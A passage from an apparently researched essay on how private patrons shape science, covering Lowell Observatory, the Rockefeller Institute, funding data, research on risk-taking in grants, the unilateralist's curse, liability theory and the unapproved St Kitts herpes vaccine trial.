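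Lowell continued to influence the observatory's research after his death in 1916. In 1927 his cousin Roger Lowell Putnam became its sole trustee and wanted to carry out "Uncle Percy's wishes", including a great book on Mars. The observatory's three astronomers copied the table of contents of one of Lowell's books as their plan, drafted parts of the new book for a year or two, then abandoned it. V. M. Slipher, who directed the observatory until 1954, strongly opposed its first outside funding, from the US Weather Bureau. While the observatory lived on Lowell's bequest, it never had to ask an outside funder to approve its research questions. In 1962 Earl Slipher published his own book on Mars, with a list of conclusions that repeated Lowell's almost word for word. In July 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft flew past the planet and sent back pictures that ended the debate over Lowell's claims.

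### What Lowell's agenda found

The same observatory later made a major discovery with an instrument that Lowell had bought to defend his observations of Venus. In April 1900 the Russian astronomer Aristarkh Belopolsky announced that Venus spun quickly, which contradicted Lowell's claim to have seen spokes on the planet. Belopolsky had used a spectrograph, which spreads light into its colours so that an astronomer can work out how fast the source is moving towards or away from Earth. Lowell ordered one, and V. M. Slipher taught himself to use it. In 1903 Slipher correctly reported no sign of a fast rotation; Venus takes 243 days to turn. Lowell announced that the result completely confirmed his visual work, although a planet can turn slowly without having spokes.

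Lowell later asked Slipher to point the spectrograph at the spiral nebulae, faint spirals of light that he suspected were planetary systems forming. Slipher found that they were moving at enormous speeds. In August 1914 he reported the speeds of fifteen nebulae to the American Astronomical Society, twelve of them receding, and the audience stood to applaud. The speeds helped show that the spirals were separate galaxies and later supported the theory that the universe is expanding. Lowell, whose guess about planetary systems was wrong, encouraged Slipher to continue.

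Lowell also spent much of his last decade looking for "Planet X", a planet beyond Neptune whose position he tried to calculate from its pull on the known planets, but he never found it. The trustee revived the search, and in 1929 the observatory hired Clyde Tombaugh, a young man from a Kansas farm with only a high-school diploma, to take and compare the photographic plates. Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930. It was not the planet Lowell had predicted, and astronomers now count it among the icy bodies of the Kuiper Belt.

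Few university departments of its size could match the discoveries of Lowell's observatory, but discoveries are a poor way to judge a research agenda. Lowell was wrong about Venus, the spirals and Planet X. The observatory succeeded because he also paid for good instruments, a careful observer and decades of time, which might have led to discoveries under a more sensible agenda too. Nobody knows what Flagstaff would have found if Douglass had stayed. The cases people remember are also a biased sample, because historians would not have written about an observatory with an equally stubborn founder and no Slipher. The harm from a wrong agenda also depends on its subject. Wrong answers about Mars hurt nobody, unlike those of the Eugenics Record Office, a privately funded American institute that collected family histories to support its backers' beliefs about heredity.

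A better test is how a patron treats an employee whose result contradicts the patron's views. Lowell failed this test with Douglass but passed it with Slipher. The most likely reason is that he had staked his reputation in print on his claims about Mars and Venus, and other astronomers had mocked him for it, whereas his idea about the spirals was a hunch he could drop without embarrassment. Slipher's result also won the observatory the respect Lowell had never managed to get. These are only two cases, but they suggest that staff should worry most about questions their patron has already answered publicly.

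### The Rockefeller Institute

The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller had no theory of disease to defend when he funded the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. The idea came from Frederick Gates, a former pastor who managed Rockefeller's giving. On holiday in 1897, Gates read a thousand-page medical textbook and learned that doctors had specific cures for only four or five diseases. He wrote a memorandum proposing an institute, and argued that even if it discovered nothing, Rockefeller's example would draw other donors into medical research.

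Rockefeller was slow to decide. His advisers studied European models such as the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and Harvard and Columbia pressed him to put the money under a university's control. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller University*, the death of his three-year-old grandson from scarlet fever finally persuaded him. He founded the institute in New York in 1901, promising $200,000 over ten years, and later added many millions. Its subject was therefore chosen because of an adviser's holiday reading and the grandson's death, and no scientist had the power to veto it.

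Rockefeller gave up control over what happened within that subject. The charter, quoted by the institute's director Simon Flexner in *The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, New York*, covered research in hygiene, medicine, surgery "and allied subjects", which excluded very little. Rockefeller University's *Mission and History* credits the original Board of Scientific Directors with creating the institute that Gates had imagined. Its members, medical scientists led by the Johns Hopkins pathologist William Welch, chose the senior researchers and oversaw the scientific work. The heads of department, as Kohler noted, picked their own problems. A separate Board of Trustees looked after the property and the money. A researcher who wanted to follow an odd result had to convince other scientists, not a Rockefeller, that it was worth the expense. In 1911 Peyton Rous found there that a virus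 could cause cancer, a discovery that had little to do with scarlet fever and led to a Nobel Prize decades later.

The Rockefeller family stayed partly involved. The institute's handbook (Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, 1937) lists the founder's son as president of both the corporation and its trustees, 36 years after the founding, and a grandson as another trustee. The trustees served fixed terms and included the physiologist Herbert Gasser, who was running the institute by then. The Rockefellers could therefore still affect how much money the institute had, but they had given up the power to end a line of research because they disliked its direction, as Lowell had done to Douglass.

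Most of this evidence comes from the institute and its successor, which would be unlikely to publicise any quiet pressure from the family. A scientific board can also distort the choice of questions, since its members can favour their friends' subjects and staff can guess what it wants, just as they do with a patron. But several scientists are less likely than one man to be committed to the same wrong answer, and they can understand a researcher's argument even if they reject it. The arrangement also suited Rockefeller, who knew that he could not judge a bacteriology experiment, whereas Lowell was sure of his own judgement about planets.

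### Where private science money goes

Two institutes are too few to show what patrons usually choose. The closest evidence comes from surveys of gifts to universities and other research bodies.

*Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2013) estimated that philanthropy paid for almost 30 per cent of research at the fifty universities that spend most on it. The estimate combined government statistics on research spending, a survey of gifts to universities, a database of foundation grants, and a list of large individual gifts. It is probably too high, because it counts as philanthropy everything that universities spend on research from their own funds, including overheads that they failed to recover from other funders. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's more recent figure, for a wider group of institutions, was 21 per cent.

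Her comparison of subjects does not depend on that assumption. She compares gifts of more than $10 million made between 2005 and 2011 with federal funding for academic research in 2008.

| Field | Share of federal funding | Share of large private gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computer science | 14% | 4% |
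| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
| Social science | 5% | 8% |

Murray found little sign that private money fills the gaps that governments leave. Donors gave most to medicine, which already had the most federal money, and least to fields such as physics. She classed medicine, engineering and energy as "translational", meaning aimed at solving a practical problem. These fields received 73 per cent of the large gifts, compared with 56 per cent of the federal money. The labels are crude, since a gift to a medical school may pay for very basic biology, but the gap in medicine is too wide for that to explain it. The case of Rockefeller's grandson suggests that donors favour medicine because they and their relatives fall ill, whereas few have a personal reason to fund particle physics.

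There are exceptions. The Gates Foundation transformed spending on malaria, which governments had neglected. After President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, Harvard scientists raised more than $40 million from private donors to continue. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, pays for dinosaur research because he thinks giving to "the usual suspects" achieves little. Like Lowell, he does some of the science himself, but he has published it in Nature rather than in a journal he owns.

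*Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) traces 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to and from organisations involved in science and higher education, using 3.6 million tax forms that American nonprofit organisations filed electronically between 2010 and 2019. The top 200 funders, 0.3 per cent of the total, gave 66 per cent of the money.

Donors favoured institutions near home. About 35 per cent of grants stayed in the donor's own state, compared with the 5 per cent expected if donors had ignored geography and each recipient had received as many grants as it actually did. Even 27 large foundations with a stated mission to advance research gave an average of 30 per cent of their money in their own states. Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that social and professional ties may explain this. If so, donors' personal contacts partly shape their research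 agendas.

Donors also tended to keep funding the same recipients. In the data, 69 per cent of grant relationships continued a year later, and one that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90 per cent chance of lasting an eighth. The typical grant was no bigger after seven years than at the start. Steady support helps a scientist with a slow project, and over nine years private funders kept 40 per cent of their recipients, compared with 32 per cent for the National Science Foundation. But a donor may also keep funding a question long after the field has lost interest in it, as happened with Mars at Flagstaff.

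Private donors tended to give to the same institutions that received substantial NSF funding, which fits Murray's finding that patrons follow government funding more than they correct it. The tax forms contain little information about each grant's purpose, and universities earmark for research only 30 to 40 per cent of what they receive. The data also exclude direct gifts from individuals and the roughly one in five foundations that still filed on paper.

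Neither survey would have counted Lowell's observatory while he was alive, because both track money from a donor to a separate organisation, and he was spending his own fortune on his own staff. They also miss founders who pay for research inside their own companies. People who fund research in these ways may well be more adventurous and more stubborn than the average donor.

A patron's choice of questions can also influence research outside his own institute. In 2011 the Allen Institute for Brain Science, set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, joined the Kavli Foundation and another charity in organising a meeting on what nanoscience could do for the study of the brain. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the meeting as the catalyst for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that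 the US government helps to fund. Conn, Kavli's former head, co-wrote the article, so this is partly a patron's account of his own influence. But if it is right, three private organisations helped to decide which neuroscience the government would fund.

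## Willingness to fund research that may fail

Private patrons often say that they back bolder science than public agencies do. The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity that funds research, says one of its programmes is for ideas with "a limited chance of succeeding" but great potential. Such claims are plausible because officials at a public agency answer to politicians, who like steady results, while a patron can lose his own money on a failed experiment without explaining himself to anybody. But a patron who tolerates failure can end up paying for idleness as easily as for discovery, so it matters when tolerance helps and whether patrons offer it.

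### Manso's model

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how to pay someone to try new things. A worker has two periods of work. In each, she can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method is less likely to work at first, but if it works once, it looks better than the conventional one. Her employer sees whether she succeeds but not which method she used.

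Suppose a biologist has a standard technique that works half the time and an idea for a new one. The idea has an even chance of being right. If it is right, the new technique works 80 per cent of the time, and if not, it never works. Her first try with the new technique therefore has a 40 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.8), lower than with the standard one. But a single success would prove the idea right, giving her a technique that works 80 per cent of the time.

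If she uses the standard technique twice, she can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success. If she tries the new one first, keeps it after a success and drops it after a failure, she can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes. Manso gives a general condition for when exploring is worth it. Let p be the chance of success with the safe method, q the chance of success on a first try with the new one, and r the new method's chance after one success. Exploring pays if

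q ≥ p − p(r − p) / (1 + r − p)

In the biologist's case, the right-hand side is about 0.385 and q is 0.4, so she should try the new technique. The advantage is small because she has only one period left to use what she learns. Over ten periods, the same plan gives her about 5.98 successes instead of 5.

Now suppose that her funder will close the laboratory if she fails in the first period. She can expect 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 successes with the standard technique and 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 with the new one, so the standard technique is the better choice. Even if the funder sincerely wants new ideas, the threat of closure gives her a reason not to try them.

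Paying her for an early success has the same effect, since the standard technique is more likely to produce one. In Manso's solution, the employer pays nothing for a success in the first period and rewards later success instead, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The employer may even do best to pay for an early failure if the new idea is a long shot, because failure is then the clearest available sign that the worker tried something new. The biologist's idea is more likely to work than that, so her employer should reward two successes in a row, which are 1.28 times as likely if she explores as if she doesn't (0.32 against 0.25). An early failure is only 1.2 times as likely (0.6 against 0.5).

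In Manso's model, the employer also has to commit to a long contract. A series of short contracts is less effective at getting people to try new methods, and it fails entirely if the new method takes much more effort than the old one. This is a problem for the claim about patrons, because a founder who pays every quarter and can stop at any time, as Musk could at OpenAI, is in effect offering short contracts, however willing he is to take risks. Manso also doesn't recommend tolerating failure everywhere. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking as well as exploration, so it can be useful where shirking is the bigger worry.

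A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support. Ederer and Manso had volunteers run a simulated lemonade stand. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only, so early mistakes did not reduce their pay. The third group explored more and was more likely to find the best strategy. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 40 per cent of those paid a share of all profits found the best location for the stand, compared with 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage.

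### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from a study of biologists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared those supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar biologists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

HHMI employs its investigators, but they stay at their universities. An appointment lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and an investigator who failed a review got two more years of funding to wind down. HHMI funded the person, so investigators could drop a project without asking permission. The standard NIH grant, the R01, paid for a particular project for three to five years, and the funding ended if a panel declined to renew it.

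HHMI chooses scientists who are already stars, so simply comparing its appointees with other scientists would not show the effect of the appointment. Azoulay and his colleagues compared the 73 scientists HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability that HHMI would have appointed them, and gave the most weight to the prize-winners who looked most like appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, rather than its level.

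Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. They moved into newer subjects and broadened their research more than the NIH scientists did.

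HHMI investigators had more hits and more flops, as Manso's theory predicts of people who take bigger risks. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, they should have had more hits and fewer flops. Some of the extra flops, though, may come from publishing more papers. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

The comparison has limits, several of which the three economists pointed out. Their weighting can only correct for differences in scientists' records. If HHMI's reviewers noticed promise that the records did not show, the scientists they chose might have succeeded without its support. HHMI also offered long appointments, freedom to change direction, expert feedback, prestige and generous funding together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Everyone in the study was among the best in the field, so the same terms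 might do much less for an average scientist.

Even taken at face value, the result is much stronger evidence for long, forgiving funding than for having a founder. By 1993 Howard Hughes had been dead for 17 years. An endowment funded his institute, professional managers ran it, and panels of scientists chose and reviewed the investigators. A government agency could adopt the same five-year terms and lenient first review without a wealthy founder.

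A living founder can offer the same security, but only by giving up some of his power to withdraw it, as Rockefeller did when he left scientific decisions to a board. He also has to tolerate successful research he dislikes. Lowell accepted years of failure in the search for Planet X, but he did not tolerate Douglass's successful experiments.

### How public agencies treat risk

As Azoulay himself has since pointed out, the HHMI study does not settle the other half of the claim, that public agencies avoid risk, because NIH scientists could be more cautious for many reasons. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested it directly in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* They examined 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015 to see whether scientists who had taken more risk in one cycle were less likely to win the next. They measured risk in four ways, controlled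 for the scientist, the institution and the grant, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Sign that a scientist took risks | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Results were either big hits or complete failures | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Papers displaced earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| Scientist moved away from their own past research | 6.9 points lower |
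| Scientist worked on something few peers were studying | 4.0 points lower |

Some of this penalty may be sensible, because scientists tend to be too optimistic about their own projects and part of a funder's job is to weed out failures. But Azoulay and Greenblatt think NIH goes too far. Among the grants it renewed, the riskier ones led to research that patents cited more often, and the penalty was larger in newer areas of research, where exploration should be most valuable. They probably underestimate the penalty, because they could see only projects that had already won a first grant. They also found that novelty on its own was associated with a higher chance of renewal, so a panel can favor new subjects and still penalize uncertain ones.

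Panels of scientists are timid when they review proposals, even though scientists complain about timid funders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccines had vindicated the mRNA researchers who had struggled for years to get support, *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) examined the reasons. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) gives several explanations. Reviewers often have to express a project's promise as a single score, so a possible breakthrough with a small chance of success can get the same score as a dull project that is sure to work. They give a proposal's methods roughly twice as much weight as its potential impact. And because panels judge proposals one by one, nobody checks whether the whole collection includes enough long shots.

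Special programmes sometimes show the same habits. The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to fund high-risk, high-reward work, but Franzoni and Veugelers report that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win its grants. In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that winners did more novel research than rejected applicants only among scientists early in their careers, and part of that gap arose because the rejected applicants had cut back on novel work. The long and generous grants did little to make established scientists more adventurous, which is evidence against drawing a simple lesson from HHMI.

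Scientists do not always do their most original work with steady money from their own institution, the closest equivalent to working for a founder. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a Japanese comparison in which projects on competitive grants were on average more novel than those on internal funds, but only for high-status scientists. For low-status scientists, they were less novel. Franzoni and Veugelers cite the same comparison as favouring internal funds, so it is weak evidence for either kind of funding.

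Public agencies also differ greatly from one another. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured how surprising papers were by how improbable the wording of their abstracts was, according to AI models whose training ended before the papers were published. Papers that experts had named as surprising scored higher than ones they had called unsurprising. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the score, the odds that a paper had funding from DARPA, the American military's agency for speculative research, were at least 2.2 times as high, while the odds that it had NIH funding were at most 0.57 times as high.

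The American government runs both DARPA, which leans towards surprising work, and NIH, which leans away from it. Part of the difference may come from subject matter, because NIH mostly funds biomedicine. A high surprise score doesn't prove that the science is good, since articles that journals later retracted scored well above average. Still, DARPA's example suggests that funding adventurous research doesn't require private money.

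### Private panels and golden tickets

Private funding does not guarantee a willingness to take risks either. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, asks reviewers to score each proposal separately before a panel meets to choose which to fund. Franzoni and Veugelers describe an analysis of its decisions from 2012 to 2022. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, a novel proposal was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than a conventional one with the same score and budget in the same round. Since the average success rate was 21.4 per cent, this reduced a novel proposal's chances by about 7 to 9 per cent. The foundation does not answer to politicians, so the caution probably came from the panels' need to agree.

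Since 2017 the Villum Foundation has hidden applicants' names from its reviewers and given each reviewer a "golden ticket", a vote that secures money for one proposal even if the other reviewers disagree. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes research, funded by the foundation, into how the scheme works. The results published so far come from interviews and surveys about how grant-holders perceive risk, so they cannot show whether the golden tickets picked better projects.

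Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind the tickets on conference papers. A large machine-learning conference publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects, so Wang could track the later citations of 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024. He compared ways of choosing which of them to accept if the conference had had room for 10 per cent more papers. Those with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those that one reviewer liked far more than the others did. The papers with a single strong supporter did about as well as papers drawn by lottery.

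This result has limitations. It comes from conference papers, which are finished work, whereas grant proposals are plans. Wang could verify later citations for only about 70 per cent of the papers. Reviewers can give many high scores but only one golden ticket per round, so they may think harder before using it. The average could also hide the rare major successes that golden tickets are meant to find. Franzoni and Veugelers cite simulations in which golden tickets led to more novel research, which is compatible with Wang's finding because novel work need not be widely cited.

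Letting one person decide has worked better in some public programmes. At ARPA-E, the American government's agency for speculative energy research, programme directors choose projects without a panel. Wang notes that they favour proposals that divide the reviewers, and that this has not significantly reduced the projects' short-term performance. Between 1990 and 2006, the National Science Foundation let its programme directors make small exploratory grants without outside review. An evaluation that Franzoni and Veugelers cite found the grants highly successful at producing transformative research, but the directors were cautious and spent only a small part of the money they were allowed to use.

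A patron who picks projects himself has, in effect, a golden ticket for every grant. He is unlikely to be as timid as those directors, because a failure will not cost him his job. But he usually knows less about the subject than they did, and if Wang's result holds for research proposals, his enthusiasm alone predicts little better than a lottery which proposals other scientists will find useful. He would probably do more for science by letting several experts choose which scientists to fund, as HHMI did, and using his freedom from politicians to keep funding them after their first failures.

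## Willingness to accept danger to other people

When an experiment fails, the patron loses the money he spent on it. If a dangerous virus escapes from his laboratory, he loses the same money and may face a lawsuit, but his neighbours may lose their lives. Because most of the harm would fall on other people, he can decide to go ahead with a dangerous experiment while risking little himself.

Two theories explain how patrons can accept too much danger to other people without being callous. One of them applies even to patrons who care only about the public good.

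### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done the same, but almost nobody had. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of a general problem. If several people can each start something that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, harmful projects will go ahead too often, because the decision effectively belongs to whoever is most optimistic.

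"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models N people who each estimate a project's value to the world. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. If the project is harmful, there is some probability p that a given person's error is large enough to make it look worthwhile. The probability that at least one person makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

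If each of five patrons independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project worthwhile, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

| Number of patrons | Chance that at least one funds the project | Chance that a majority would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | less than 0.001% |

Majority votes are safer in larger groups because individual errors tend to cancel out, but the most mistaken member of a larger group is likely to be further from the truth. If 600 billionaires independently considered a harmful project, and each had only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to fund it, there would be a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

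Private money lets an unlikely project go ahead if just one funder believes in it. This is an advantage when the risk is only scientific, because a funder who is wrong bears the loss. The unilateralist's curse arises when a mistake would also harm other people.

The calculation assumes that the patrons' errors are independent, that they all consider the project, and that any one of them can afford it alone. Real patrons talk to each other and may hire the same advisers. If five patrons always agreed, the chance of a mistake would be 10 per cent whether they acted alone or voted. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, at least one would fund the project about 25 per cent of the time, and a majority would approve it about 5 per cent of the time. Shared judgement therefore makes it less likely that any patron funds the project, but it makes a vote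 a weaker safeguard.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can pool their information or defer to the group. A patron who cannot consult the others can instead estimate the project's value on the assumption that he is its most optimistic judge. In one version of the model, harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, and errors in judging them are as large as the typical differences between projects. Two people should then each act only if the project looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than doing nothing. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

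Such a rule would also stop good projects that most people misjudge. Suppose a project is beneficial but each of five patrons has a 60 per cent chance of thinking it harmful. If each can act alone, the chance that somebody funds it is 92 per cent (1 − 0.6^5). If a majority must agree, it is 32 per cent. For years, funders turned down the research that led to mRNA vaccines. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone on these grounds, and points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that there is little historical support for their principle.

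The objection is strong against a rule that covers all research. It is weaker for projects that could cause irreversible harm, because a patron who wrongly holds back can reconsider, or somebody else can fund the work later. But if the project is a treatment for a disease, delay also harms patients.

### The judgment-proof problem

Bostrom and his colleagues assume that everyone wants to do good, whereas *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) assumes that people weigh only their own gains and losses. Someone is judgment-proof if he cannot pay all the damages a court might award against him. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. He will therefore take up dangerous activities too readily and spend too little on making them safe.

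Suppose a laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would do $500 million of damage. Better containment would cost $2 million and halve that chance, preventing $5 million of expected damage (1 per cent of $500 million), so the laboratory ought to build it. But if the laboratory has only $20 million, it can lose no more than that in a leak. The containment then saves it just $200,000 in expected losses, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will not build it.

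That calculation assumes strict liability, where the laboratory pays for any leak it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so building the containment removes its liability. For a laboratory with $150 million, building it would save $1.5 million under strict liability, which is too little to justify the cost, but $3 million under negligence, which is enough. The laboratory with $20 million would save only $400,000 under negligence and would still not build it.

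Insurance could fill the gap, but judgment-proof people have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay. A government could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), such rules can keep out people with few assets whose activities are worth allowing, and compulsory insurance tends to improve safety only where the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can easily check that a laboratory has an air filter but will struggle to tell whether staff report their mistakes.

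A laboratory can be judgment-proof even when its patron is rich. Shareholders can normally lose only what they put into a company, and donors to a charity do not normally owe its debts. A patron with $4 billion could pay for the $500 million leak eight times over, but if he gives a separate company $20 million to run the laboratory, victims can generally collect only what the company has, plus any insurance. A court might let them pursue his own fortune if he took part in the wrongdoing or used the company's bank account as his own. Otherwise, his fortune is available to them only if he chooses to use it. For a sufficiently large disaster, such as a pandemic, even his whole fortune would not be enough.

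A founder who runs his institute faces more legal risk than one who only funds it. KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reports that US prosecutors can charge a company officer with a misdemeanour under the food and drug laws without proving that he intended or even knew of the offence. This gives an officer a reason to find out what his laboratory is doing. A patron who holds no office has a legal reason to stay uninvolved, which is bad for safety if he is the only person the staff cannot ignore.

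This problem also affects any small start-up with dangerous equipment. Shavell's model does not include the fear of scandal, which a patron who wants history to remember him as a benefactor may feel more strongly than the fear of a court judgment.

### The St Kitts trial

William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had developed a live but weakened herpes virus that he hoped would work as a vaccine. He had a PhD but was not a physician. In 2011 doctors found that he had a rare nasal cancer, and he concluded that he would probably not live long enough to get the vaccine approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. He injected himself more than two dozen times. According to the Illinois Times, a federal official later wrote that Halford had apparently also tested the vaccine on at least 15 other people between 2011 and 2014. He gave some of them their injections in hotel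 rooms in Springfield, Illinois.

In 2015 Halford founded a company, Rational Vaccines, with Agustín Fernández, a Hollywood filmmaker. From April to August 2016 he ran a trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts for 20 people with herpes, most of them American and some British. The plan was to give them three injections over three months, in a house instead of a clinic. Neither an ethics committee nor the FDA monitored the trial, as the consent forms acknowledged. Halford told Fernández that he had made the vaccine outside the United States but never told him where. Most of these details come from KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial*, for which reporters interviewed five participants.

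Three of the five described troubling symptoms. A web developer in his twenties reported tiredness, ringing in his ears and slurred speech after one dose, and said Halford had blamed a cold. A Colorado woman said the second dose gave her numbness and a 30-day outbreak of herpes, and that Halford dropped her from the trial after she complained. She remembered Fernández telling her that she had signed the form and known the risks. A third participant reported severe stomach pain. Halford had promised to follow everyone for a year, but he stopped sending questionnaires to two people who said they had been dropped. Several participants said that when outbreaks returned after the trial, Halford and Fernández offered them booster shots. One said Halford gave him the booster at an office in Illinois, where injecting an unapproved vaccine breaks FDA rules.

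Other participants were grateful. Richard Mancuso, who used to have 25 to 30 outbreaks a year, told the Illinois Times that he went 15 months without one and then had three or four a year. The company said 17 people had completed the course, with "stunning reductions" in symptoms. A scientific journal rejected Halford's paper in December 2016, and one reviewer called it "partly a vision, partly science, and partly wishful thinking". With so few patients and such patchy follow-up, nobody can say whether the vaccine caused the good outcomes or the bad ones.

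Halford died in June 2017, and the first press reports about the trial appeared two months later. The health ministry of St Kitts and Nevis said that nobody had approached it or the island's medical board, according to KFF Health News' *St. Kitts Launches Probe Of Herpes Vaccine Tests On U.S. Patients*. Fernández replied that Halford had told him he had spoken to local authorities. The government opened an investigation but had published no findings when the Illinois Times revisited the case five years after Halford's death. In Illinois, SIU stopped all its herpes research and concluded that Halford had broken its rules and federal law. The FDA began a criminal investigation, and SIU handed over more than 2,000 documents in response to a federal subpoena, but no charges followed. In September 2022 the federal office that protects research volunteers told SIU that it would not face sanctions.

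As far as anyone has shown, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a critic of the FDA, did not pay for the trial. The first report, KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*, opened by describing "a group of wealthy libertarians" backing the offshore testing and named him among the investors. Later KFF Health News reports placed his investment after the trial. The company announced his firm's pledge in April 2017, eight months after the trial finished. Fernández has given the same order of events, most recently in *Talk from Rational Vaccine CEO* (Nicholson, 2026), where he recalls raising the money for the trial himself and getting some from Thiel afterwards. Accounts of the amount differ. The company first gave a figure of $7 million from Thiel's firm and a related fund, and Fernández later said that Thiel had given $5 million of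 the $42 million raised.

Fernández is not a fully reliable witness. In 2017 he told reporters that he did not have herpes, but in 2026 he said he had suffered for years from severe cold sores, which a herpes virus causes, until Halford's injections stopped them. However, his account of the order of payments agrees with that of the journalists who were most critical of him.

Fernández was therefore the patron of the St Kitts trial, since he had put his own money into the company. Thiel and the other later investors are responsible for rewarding a company that had skipped independent review. Skipping review was part of the attraction for at least one of them, the retired banker Bartley Madden, who called the vaccine "a test case" and said the FDA was standing in the way. Thiel declined to answer questions, so his reasons are unknown.

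The trial resembles the unilateralist's curse in that one person's agreement outweighed several refusals. Halford had failed to get federal funding or an ethics committee, and Terri Warren, a nurse practitioner who had worked with him on an earlier, approved study, told him "absolutely not". Fernández's agreement was enough for the trial to go ahead, but he was hardly an independent judge, because he had taken the vaccine and learned about it from Halford. It is also unclear whether the project was harmful on balance. The worst failures were in the care taken, and an ethics committee might have allowed a trial of this vaccine with a proper clinic, a known manufacturer and a year of follow-up.

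Shavell's theory is a better guide to those failures. Halford was judgment-proof because he expected to die before any court could reach him. His company was a year old, with little history or business to protect. Three people he had injected, two of them on St Kitts, sued the company in 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Participants In Rogue Herpes Vaccine Research Take Legal Action*, and the case was still pending more than four years later. Any compensation will probably have to come from money that investors put in after the alleged injuries.

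The theory also predicts that the company would become more careful as it acquired more to lose, and in some ways it did. It consulted the FDA, which told it to repeat the first trial in the United States, and the British regulator gave its vaccine a fast-track designation in 2021. Fernández says the company spent about $40 million to meet manufacturing standards. Halford's death and the need for approval before selling in large markets may each explain some of the change. The change was also incomplete. By February 2026, patients could buy the still unapproved vaccine for $9,000 in Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, or for €12,000 in Munich, according to the Herpes Viruses Association's *Update on RVx*.

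Halford's trial is a mild example of endangering others, because its volunteers knew they were taking a risk, though they did not know how carelessly he would treat their complaints. A leak from a virus laboratory, or an AI system that causes damage outside the institute, would affect people who had not agreed to take any risk.

### Patrons who pay for caution

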